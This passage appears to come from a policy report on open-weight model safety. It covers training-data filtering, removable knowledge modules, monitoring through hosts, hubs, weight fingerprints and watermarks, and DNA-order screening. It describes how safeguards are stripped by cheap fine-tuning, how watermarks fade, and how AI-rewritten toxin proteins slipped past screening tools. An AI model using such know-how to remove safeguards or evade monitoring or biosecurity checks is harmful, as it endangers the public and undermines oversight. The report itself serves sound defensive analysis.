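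Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured its model against a changing standard, by its own rules and without outside oversight. SecureBio took part in the testing, but OpenAI set the threshold and made the decision. Their criticism applies more strongly to other developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release. The UK AI Security Institute considers the two most important measures for open models to be audits by people with full access to the weights and careful choice of training data.

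OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data, with disappointing results. It removed some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. When neither refused to answer, the two models did about equally well on biology.

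This does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*. A model may well still learn a fact that appears in 50 training documents instead of 100, whereas O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document they flagged. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the details of the filtering matter a great deal, though developers rarely publish enough of them to compare.

### Keeping risky knowledge in a removable part

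A filter has to remove nearly all the dangerous text from the training data to work. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, using Spanish to represent dangerous knowledge. If the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, the model learned noticeably more Spanish. But a stricter filter also removes more useful text. They report that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless.

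Their alternative trains the model on all the text but controls where it stores what it learns. They reserve a small part of the network for the risky subject. Text labelled as risky changes only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text labelled as safe, they switch off the reserved part, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text without a clear label can change any weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which deletes what they held.

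The method tolerates missing labels because the reserved weights soon become good at the risky subject, so unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. In one run, the training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of it.

Shilov and colleagues also removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as much text as it did after unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge once training is over. The method resisted restoration as well as strict filtering did. However, the model learned everything else more slowly, a slowdown equivalent to needing about 5 or 6% more computing.

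Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the AE Studio and Anthropic research that Amodei mentioned in his reply on open weights. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can keep or delete each module independently, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. The developer could serve the full version to vetted users and publish a version without the risky modules. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes a similar pairing for closed models, but filtering requires a separate training run for each version.

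The modules performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, and both methods removed more as the models grew. When half the labels were missing, the modules did much better than filtering. The stripped model predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model matched one 85% of the way through. The 60% figure is high partly because much of what a small model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English.

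Image generators may benefit too. *Pristine Models* (2026) describes one that learns unsafe visual concepts in a detachable branch, and reports that this gives stronger protection than unlearning those concepts after training.

All these methods require a developer to train a new model from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to modify an existing one. It works on models made up of many small sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few handle each token. The researchers, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, added new experts, trained the model to send dangerous subjects to them, and then removed those experts. In a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights, the score on the biology questions fell from 83% to 32%, not far above guessing. General knowledge fell from 82% to 77%. Across the models they tested, more than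 half of the loss in general knowledge was in biology and health.

They also compared the methods after ordinary fine-tuning. With the best unlearning method, the Qwen model's biology score rose from 44% back to 78%, while with theirs it rose only from 32% to 43%. But they removed the extra experts after fine-tuning, so the experts could absorb much of the relearned knowledge. Only the developer can do this, before release, because the published model no longer has the experts. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the safeguard would hold up if someone downloaded the model and fine-tuned it.

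Hostile retraining remains the least tested part of this research. Roland and colleagues tested it with only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and expect a more determined attacker to recover part of the lost ability.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Filtering training data works better for some kinds of knowledge than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but does little to change a model's general tendencies. When other teams filtered toxic language out of training data, some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into producing it than unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues add that filtering out a whole scientific field has worked better than filtering out a very specialised topic within it.

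Hacking does not fit this pattern well. Someone who repairs a flaw has to understand how an intruder could use it, and most of what an intruder needs is ordinary knowledge of how programs and networks behave. Removing all of that knowledge from a model would make it a poor programming assistant. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to separate a harmful ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

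A model can also learn to hack from practice, without training on text about hacking. Z.ai made all of GLM-5.3's gains after the base model's pretraining, so filtering the pretraining data would not have affected them. When OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss model failed at hacking, it was mostly for general reasons, such as misjudging how long a command would take or abandoning a promising approach. Fixing those faults to improve a model as a programming agent will probably also make it better at hacking.

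The modular experiments did include cybersecurity, and the scores fell. Jin and colleagues cut the Qwen model's score on a multiple-choice security test from 58% to 28%. But neither they nor Roland and colleagues asked a model to carry out a break-in, so they measured lost knowledge more than lost skill. There were also signs that cybersecurity overlaps with other abilities. In one of Google's Gemma models, the same treatment lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 71% to 54%, although later training reversed most of the drop.

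Removing information about attacks from a model, even cleanly, would have a drawback for defenders. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model in July because it could analyse an attack, and a version without that information might have been little help.

### What it costs to undo a safeguard

Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make this burdensome. Strengthening a safeguard gains nothing once undoing it is about as hard as getting the same ability another way, because the attacker will then take the other route.

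The computing needed to undo such a safeguard is too cheap to be an obstacle. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for under $100. Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning takes only hours on rented machines.

The text itself may cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection of biology documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce, although it was designed to be fairly harmless. Dangerous material would be harder to assemble, and the people able to do it are mostly those who least need the model's help. Filtering should therefore hinder novices most, and they are the people OpenAI's High threshold is about. It would hardly affect a state weapons programme with its own biologists.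 Zhang argues that developers should specify an attacker's money, skill and time before they test a model, and those assumptions largely determine whether this safeguard passes.

Filtering protects much less when the missing data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that predict how proteins behave, which are useful in medicine but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. When they left viral proteins out of the training data, the models got worse at viruses but stayed about as good at everything else. But the researchers already had the missing protein sequences, and restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 of computing, even for their largest model, which had 3 billion weights. A model 20 times larger took at least 30 times as much computing to restore. If that trend continued, which nobody has tested, restoring a model a hundred times larger than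 their biggest would cost at least thousands of dollars.

An attacker stopped by one model's safeguards may be able to switch to another model. OpenAI's tests suggested that open-weight models about as good at biology as gpt-oss already existed, so even a perfect filter would have given little protection in August 2025. A built-in safeguard helps most in a model that is clearly ahead of every other open model, and that benefit lasts only until somebody publishes an unfiltered model that is just as good. Developers would gain much more from filtering if they all did it, so it is encouraging that Z.ai helped write Tse and colleagues' recommendation.

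Undoing the safeguards also has to be difficult and expensive for everyone who might share the resulting model. Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, and people who download one need neither skill nor money. It would be harder to make a filtered model dangerous, but if one well-funded group did it and published the new weights, everyone else could download them.

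## What monitoring an open model could mean

A safeguard in the weights lasts until somebody removes it and shares the modified model, and the developer may never find out. Kim (2026), in *The Open-Weight Problem*, calls open-weight models "unmonitorable". Tse and colleagues come close to agreeing in the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, where they call monitoring after release "methodologically underdeveloped". Z.ai made this admission only a few months after publishing GLM-5.3.

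But Tse and colleagues also list several indirect ways to learn what happens to a released model, and other researchers are testing more. How well these work depends a lot on what someone is trying to monitor.

### Uses, copies, derivatives and effects

Monitoring can mean watching every request people send to a model and every answer they get. It can also mean tracking where each copy of the model's files is and who has it. A developer might instead track which modified versions exist and what each descends from. Or people can look for effects in the world, such as break-ins and fake images, without knowing much about the model behind them.

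The provider of a hosted model gets the first three almost automatically, though it often has to guess at the effects.

With an open-weight model, different people see different parts of how it is used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that when someone downloads the weights, the developer loses its controls "with respect to that copy". But a company that runs its own copy for paying customers can monitor them about as well as the original developer could have.

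### Who needs a host

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in a computer's fast memory. Developers often publish each weight as a 16-bit number, and users can compress it to four bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality. GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights would then take about 377 gigabytes, which would barely fit on five data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A few expensive desktop machines have enough memory, but many people who want to use GLM-5.3 will have to rent hardware from a host.

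A model with 30 billion weights stored at four bits each needs about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good graphics card in a personal computer. Real files are somewhat larger. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) gives 4.4 gigabytes for a four-bit version of a model with 7 billion weights, where the same calculation gives 3.5.

Hosts can therefore see much of what people do with the largest open models, but little of what they do with small ones. People who strip out safeguards often choose small models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that 41% of the stripped models and related files it identified on Hugging Face had between 3 and 8 billion weights. At four bits per weight, models of that size need roughly 1.5 to 4 gigabytes, so an ordinary laptop can run them.

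This division is fairly convenient for now, because GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability made it worrying, is too big to run on most home computers. That may change, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability has kept falling. If a 30-billion-weight model can one day do what GLM-5.3 does, hosts will no longer see much of that use.

### Inference hosts and cloud companies

A company that runs an open model for customers could use the same kinds of classifiers and account reviews that Anthropic uses on Claude. According to Tse and colleagues, the main controls left after a model's release are the sites that distribute it and the companies that host it, which can check customers and monitor usage.

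A cloud company that only rents out machines sees less. It knows who pays, how many chips they use and how much data goes in and out. Because the customer installs the model, the company would have to inspect the customer's machine to read the requests, which few businesses would accept. Identity checks could still help investigators trace an attack afterwards, and it might be worth questioning an unknown customer who suddenly rents enough chips to fine-tune a very large model.

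Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much open-model use passes through hosts. The closest data come from OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to models run by many companies. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the text on OpenRouter that could be classified as coming from an open or a closed model. NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report puts their share at about a third in late 2025.

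These figures are weak evidence about the whole market. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it, because it covers a limited selection of users and models and is skewed toward models that customers can't easily get elsewhere. Every request on OpenRouter also goes to a host, so the data can't show how many people run models privately. The data do show that a large amount of open-model use happens where a company could monitor it.

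There seems to be no public survey of whether those companies do so, and the available examples aren't encouraging. AI Forensics found moderation on only 3% of the image tools it audited on Hugging Face. 10a Labs describes a commercial host that offers 144 models, including some whose safeguards were deliberately removed. The host commissioned one of those itself. A company that advertises a lack of restrictions has little reason to look for misuse.

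Because customers can switch hosts, this kind of monitoring works best when nearly all hosts do it. That may be possible for the largest models, since relatively few companies have the hardware to serve them cheaply, but it looks much harder for a model that any small business can run on one machine.

### What download counts reveal

Hubs, the sites where developers share models, have some data on copies. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at the hub Hugging Face, used its internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. The records cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, counting at most one download of a model per user per day.

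Even these cleaned-up counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Some software downloads models automatically. Longpre and colleagues cite a popular program for running models that fetches a small, old one whenever its developers test a change. To reduce this effect, the researchers sometimes count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. A single download might also serve either one student or a company with a million customers.

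Many people also get a model from someone other than its developer. The account lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models in compressed form, had 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, the largest share of any account. DeepSeek had 9.6%. GLM-5.3 could therefore have far more or far fewer users than the 410,074 monthly downloads on its own page.

A developer can learn more about who has its model by asking people to identify themselves before they download it. The Swiss model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) has a gated download, which records each person's agreement to its acceptable-use policy. This gives the developer a list of the first recipients. But the licence lets those recipients pass the model on to others, who don't go through the gated download.

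The conditions attached to a model also tend to disappear as people modify and reuse it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) followed licences from models into the applications built on them and found that licences with specific restrictions on use carried over only 0.4% of the time. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that the descriptions published with models get shorter from one generation of derivatives to the next. After a few steps, even an honest user may not know what the original developer prohibited.

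### Following derivatives on a hub

Hugging Face lets people state which model theirs was derived from, but this is optional and nobody verifies it. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the site had 2.9 million repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) in July 2026, and earlier research had found that more than 60% of models had no stated parent. The 40 derivatives listed on GLM-5.3's page are therefore a minimum.

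Outsiders can still learn a lot from what people post publicly. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for words used to advertise models stripped of their safeguards and used an AI model to sort the results. For January 2024 to March 2026, it found 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 repackaged versions of such models. These counts are rough because the search could not find stripped models that aren't advertised as such, and some repositories may contain the same weights.

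The repackaged versions make removal much less effective, because if Hugging Face deletes the original, versions under other accounts and copies on other sites remain. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on stripped models. Of the applications' instruction pages, 43% mentioned a rival distribution service and only 14% mentioned a direct download from Hugging Face.

However, three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged versions, so a hub trying to slow the spread could start by watching a few accounts. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, which had made up 11% of the total. People who already had copies kept them. But the UK AI Security Institute thinks that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a developer can speed up the decline of a dangerous version by offering a safer replacement.

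### Fingerprints in the weights

A hub can examine a model's weights to trace its origins instead of relying on what the uploader says. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative still closely resembles its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that compares samples from the same positions in two models. On a scale where identical samples score 1, a compressed version of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

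For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes around two minutes. At that speed, one computer would need 11 years to check 2.9 million repositories one at a time, but a hundred computers could finish in 40 days. A large hub could easily check every new upload.

In its creators' own test, the tool found the correct parent for all 13 models scored, and none of the 107 false pairs reached the threshold for a match. But the sample is small, and zero false matches in 107 pairs would not be surprising even if the true error rate were 2 or 3%. On a site with millions of models, that rate would produce tens of thousands of false accusations.

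Another method did worse in *AttnDiff* (2026), which tested fingerprints on 36 derivatives of a Llama model and 33 unrelated models. At one setting, it caught every derivative but also flagged 8 of the unrelated models, so only 82% of its flags were correct. Most models on a hub are unrelated to any given parent. Among 10,000 models with 100 derivatives, the same error rates would produce about 2,400 false matches, and only 4% of the flags would be correct. A stricter setting would reduce the false matches but might miss some derivatives.

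Neither method works without access to the weights, as when a company offers a model only through its own service. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) tests a way to reconstruct models' family trees from the probabilities they assign to given pieces of text. Fine-tuning raises a model's probabilities for the text it trained on, and later generations inherit some of the increase. The method picked the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about one time in six for guessing. But each tree had only seven or nine models, and the researchers knew all the tasks involved and had the actual training examples, information an investigator would seldom have.

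Weight comparisons also can't detect distillation, because a model trained on another's answers doesn't inherit its weights. Casper and colleagues note that models merged from several parents remain difficult to trace, and that people may hide a model's origins on purpose. Bin Adil and Aamir have made progress with merges, in one case recovering the proportions of a three-model mix to within about one percentage point.

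Family trees are useful mainly for warnings. Ogawa and colleagues note that prompts designed to defeat a parent model often defeat its descendants too. If researchers find such a prompt, a hub with a reliable tree could alert everyone who publishes an affected version. The tree wouldn't show what anyone does with the models. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though criminals can get around it. The Institute expects the main obstacle to be building the methods into the hubs.

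Casper and colleagues also describe proof of training, which would let a developer prove cryptographically how it had trained a model, for example that it had left out particular data. A buyer could then check a claim about filtered training data instead of trusting it. The method currently requires far too much computation to use on a large model.

### Watermarks in the output

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that readers don't notice but a detector can find. Providers of hosted models can add one as the model generates text. Anyone running an open-weight model could turn that step off, so researchers have tried to put the watermark into the weights.

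*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters the last layer of a model so that it slightly favours certain words, chosen according to the meaning of the text so far. The developer publishes the altered model and keeps the original. To test whether a passage came from the published model, the developer calculates how much more likely its words are under the altered version than under the original.

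The detector found nearly all of the unmodified model's 200-token passages while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary text. Compressing the model made almost no difference. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on a common set of instructions, the detector still caught nearly every news-style passage, but only about 70% of the model's answers to instructions, which are closer to what people use these models for.

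Other watermarks have proved more fragile. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, the detection rate in *MarkTune* (2025) fell from 96% to 75% after compression and to 58% after merging with another model. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a detection rate of 43% after a short period of fine-tuning and 17% after a longer one. The tests differ too much to rank the watermarks fairly. People routinely make all these changes for innocent reasons, so a watermark may become harder to detect without anyone trying to remove it.

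The developer also has to add the mark before release, so OpenStamp can't protect GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model already released without it. Developers have shown little interest so far. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and found no mention of watermarks or other ways to trace a model.

A watermark can show that a passage probably came from a particular model, but it can't identify who produced it or why. It also helps only with material that someone finds and tests. It could help estimate how much propaganda or fraud comes from a particular model, but an intruder who uses a model to break into a network may leave little text behind.

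False alarms are another reason to use watermarks for estimates more than for accusations. A social network that tested 10 million human posts a day at a 1% error rate would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their detector's scores on unmarked text vary with the source, so an error rate measured on news articles may not hold for school essays.

### Looking for effects

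People can also monitor an open model indirectly. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of similar hosted models to infer what people are doing with downloaded ones. Anthropic has seen everyone from state agencies to individuals use Claude to run long attacks, so a company defending its network can reasonably assume that some people are doing the same with GLM-5.3.

Hosted models also tend to gain new abilities before open ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts their lead at about six months and argues that, if the hosted models are themselves safe, they can use the time to warn of dangerous open ones and help people prepare. The argument concerns AI systems that might try to take power, but the lead could also help people prepare for misuse. If a new kind of fraud appears on a hosted service in January, banks might have until summer before criminals can carry it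 out with an open model on their own computers.

This method reveals kinds of misuse rather than particular cases, and providers choose how much to publish. It is also biased, because some people use open models to avoid a provider's monitoring. Offenders who make sexual images of children do this, so a provider that finds few such images on its own service can't conclude that they are rare.

Incident reports start with the harm a model has caused. Tse and colleagues want developers, model hubs and others to share warnings and coordinate their responses. The weak point is identifying the model responsible. Hugging Face learned which model had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward, and no developer could do the same for a private copy of an open-weight model. Laws can require developers to report serious incidents, but developers can report only the incidents they hear about.

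The Internet Watch Foundation shows that such monitoring can work without attribution. Its analysts count abuse images without having to identify the generator that made each one. Their figures were a clear warning of the jump in AI-generated videos in 2025. This work takes trained staff, legal permission and steady funding, and few other harms have an organisation that counts them so carefully.

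Public evaluation after release measures what a model can do, which helps defenders decide what to prepare for. Anyone can repeat a test on an open-weight model later, as Japan's AI Safety Institute did with GLM-5.3, because the published file doesn't change. A hosted model is harder to retest because its provider may update it at any time.

Such tests often arrive late. The American government's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out about three weeks after the weights, when many people had already downloaded them. Evaluators also can't keep up with derivatives. Casper and colleagues say testing thousands of them, including what each could do after further fine-tuning, would cost too much with present methods. A sensible compromise would be to test the few most-downloaded derivatives and use family trees to estimate which others probably behave similarly.

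### Locked weights and chips that report

Some researchers would rather build control into the files or the hardware. Tse and colleagues describe encrypting the weights so that a model runs only after an authorised party unlocks it, with the keys managed inside the chip. They call the idea promising but say nobody has demonstrated it on a leading model.

Casper and colleagues discuss a similar scheme that ties a model to specific, secure hardware. They also consider homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with scrambled data without unscrambling it. A developer could publish an encrypted model but keep the only means of encrypting users' requests, so everyone would have to go through its servers. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but GLM-5.3 is thousands of times larger.

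In either case, users couldn't run the model independently, and Casper and colleagues say that such releases are not "open-weight" in the traditional sense. They suggest using these releases as steps toward a full release, while a developer still wants to see how people use the model. A company that wants a model no provider or government can switch off would not get one with locked weights.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for leaving the weights open and moving control to the chips, because governments can inspect and count physical objects. A chip might report how much computing its owner does, or refuse certain work without permission. A government could use the same controls for censorship, so the essay proposes that several countries must agree before anyone activates a restriction. It also calls for public logs, independent audits and powers that expire unless legislators renew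 them.

How intrusive this would be depends largely on the size of the models. For a model the size of GLM-5.3, controls on data-centre chips would cover most users, and most owners of those chips are companies. For a 30-billion-weight model, the controls would have to cover the graphics cards in home computers. Many people would reject that, and cards already in use would remain outside the system for years. A report of computing volume would also look much the same whether the owner was translating novels or writing malicious software.

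### Privacy and partial warning

So Kim is right in the strict sense that seeing every private use of an open model would require either locking the weights or watching personal computers, which would be a digital version of Bostrom's Panopticon.

The privacy objection is strong because many people choose open models for privacy. A hospital may want help with patient records that it can't legally send elsewhere, and a dissident may have good reason to fear any log. Privacy was also one reason Hugging Face analysed the July break-in on its own machines. Monitoring private copies would remove this benefit for everyone, while a skilled attacker might be able to disable the monitoring.

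But most of the methods don't require reading anyone's private conversations. Hubs examine files that people have chosen to publish, evaluators test the model without involving its users, and incident reports come from victims. Only hosts would read requests, and their customers have already chosen to send them to another company. Some customers might still object, so a host should at least tell them what it inspects and how long it keeps the records.

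Partial monitoring can also give a reliable warning while stopping very little misuse. Suppose that 200 groups are using an open model for the same new kind of fraud. One in ten rents from a host that looks for misuse, and the host notices one in five of those. Each group has a 2% chance of being noticed. If the cases are independent, hosts have a 98% chance of noticing at least one group, and on average they will notice four. That would be enough to alert banks and the police, even though about 196 groups would carry on.

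A warning is less useful for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because nobody can withdraw the copies already in use. Hosts can still block the kind of request involved, hubs can stop distributing the worst derivatives, and software companies can quickly release a fix. The developer can also hold back its next model, and Tse and colleagues recommend monitoring partly to guide such decisions.

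The same calculation is much less reassuring for a rare catastrophe. If only one group is trying to make a dangerous virus, it has a 2% chance of being noticed, and probably less, because careful people will avoid hosts that check. There may be no earlier, smaller cases to learn from. Society has to rely on the developer's judgement before release and on obstacles outside the computer, such as the difficulty of getting the necessary DNA, to prevent that kind of misuse.

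## Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs physical material as well as instructions. Biologists routinely buy DNA from companies that build it to order, and *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* warns that a buyer could use this DNA to create a pathogen without having a live sample. Nearly all customers want the DNA for things like vaccines, diagnostic tests or research. A supplier that checks its orders can refuse the rare dangerous one, whether the buyer's plan came from a hosted model, a private copy of an open-weight model or a textbook.

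If these checks work well, it matters less for biology that nobody controls a downloaded model.

Screening DNA orders is an older practice than today's AI. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily.

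### What a supplier checks

The think tank IFP points out that a DNA order provides useful information about both what someone is buying and who is buying it.

The customer sends the supplier a sequence, the string of letters that describes the DNA. Software compares it with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software checks both the DNA and the protein a cell would build from it. If either is similar enough to an entry in the databases, the supplier looks at the order more closely.

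An order that matches part of a dangerous virus may be legitimate, for example if it comes from a vaccine laboratory. The supplier therefore also checks the customer's identity and institution, and whether the stated research makes sense. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group, commits its members to screening both sequences and customers.

This screening resembles what the provider of a hosted model does with classifiers and account checks. The DNA supplier has an easier job in one respect, because it has days to decide whether to ship an order, while a chatbot's user expects an answer in seconds.

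Screening software does well on familiar threats. The American standards agency, NIST, sent the makers of several screening tools a set of sequences without saying which were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool flagged more than 95% of the dangerous ones. But the software helps only if suppliers use it well. In a 2024 test described by UNMC, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bought genetic material that suppliers should have refused to send.

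Real attempts to order DNA for harmful use seem to be very rare. Twist Bioscience, a large American supplier, referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, thinks the number of people trying to misuse the technology "may be very close to zero". Twist's count is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only people who ordered from a company known for screening, and a careful attacker would probably have gone elsewhere.

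### Proteins that AI had rewritten

Screening by similarity relies on a dangerous protein having a sequence like one on the list. AI design tools make this less reliable because they can propose a protein with a very different sequence that should fold into nearly the same shape and might do the same job. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning.

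Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested four screening tools on about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. The team, led from Microsoft, included DNA suppliers and makers of screening software. They generated the variants with open-source design tools, which nobody can monitor or withdraw. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

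The tools recognised nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team kept the problem quiet while it spent ten months developing a patch and distributing it to DNA companies around the world.

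After the fix, the tools flagged 72% of all the variants on average. They caught 97% of the variants that computer measures suggested were more likely to work, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier account by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. The second figure matters more, since a toxin that doesn't work is harmless even if it passes screening. But that figure depends on computer predictions of which variants work. About 3% of the variants rated more likely to work still got through, and nobody knows how many of those would be dangerous.

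An attacker could keep ordering new variants. If each had an independent 3% chance of passing the screen, an attacker who ordered 20 would have about a 46% chance of receiving at least one. The attacker should also expect about 19 of the orders to raise an alarm, and still wouldn't know whether a variant that arrived worked. Checking customers and reporting suspicious orders are therefore about as important as the screening software.

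The same group published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), in July 2026. They broke the rewritten sequences into pieces to test whether the four patched tools would still recognise them. Two did so reliably. Of the others, one missed too many pieces and the other raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. The test used only variants that at least three of the tools had already caught when intact, so it reveals little about the variants that had escaped detection.

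They also cite laboratory work on harmless proteins, which suggests that today's design tools may not be good enough to change a protein beyond recognition while keeping it working. They expect better tools to be able to do so. Screening would then have to predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it looks like, and no such system is ready for suppliers to use.

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, praised the study but asked "what vulnerabilities don't we know about". In this case, friendly researchers found the flaw first and had ten months to fix it.

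### What novices managed in a laboratory

A person who gets the DNA still has to do laboratory work to use it. Much of the fear about AI and biology is that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through that work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience.

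All participants had internet access, and the researchers randomly chose half to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA.

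The main outcome was whether people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group got further through most of the steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where anything below 1 would mean AI hindered them. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource.

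This trial is the best public evidence on the question, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that would welcome a reassuring result. But the researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

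The trial can't show what later models can do. Its participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, which are now several generations old. In the DNA assembly task, these models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, mistakes that newer models may well make less often. People also now have more practice using AI than the participants had in the summer of 2025.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the DNA, so nobody had to get an order past a supplier. If better models make the laboratory work easier, checks on DNA orders will have to stop more of the people who try. Leaving dangerous biology out of an open model's training data would help by keeping the laboratory work hard for novices.

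### Who has to screen

There seems to be no current independent count of how much of the market screens its orders. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification* says that adoption is still limited and that cost is a major barrier. Ticong reports that some suppliers don't screen at all.

Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder and the trial's other funder, has set goals for 2030 that suggest screening still has large gaps. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to check both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If four in five suppliers screened, and each of those caught nine in ten dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have a 72% chance of being stopped. But an attacker who knew which suppliers don't screen would use one of those. Monrad and colleagues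 therefore also want to make it hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

The United States tightened its rules on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use NIST-verified software to check every order of 50 or more genetic letters. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. A 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers' own word that they were complying.

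The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. Many suppliers serve customers with and without federal funding and may decide to screen them all, but a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. NIST also has no guaranteed budget for the work. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market, but neither had passed by mid-November.

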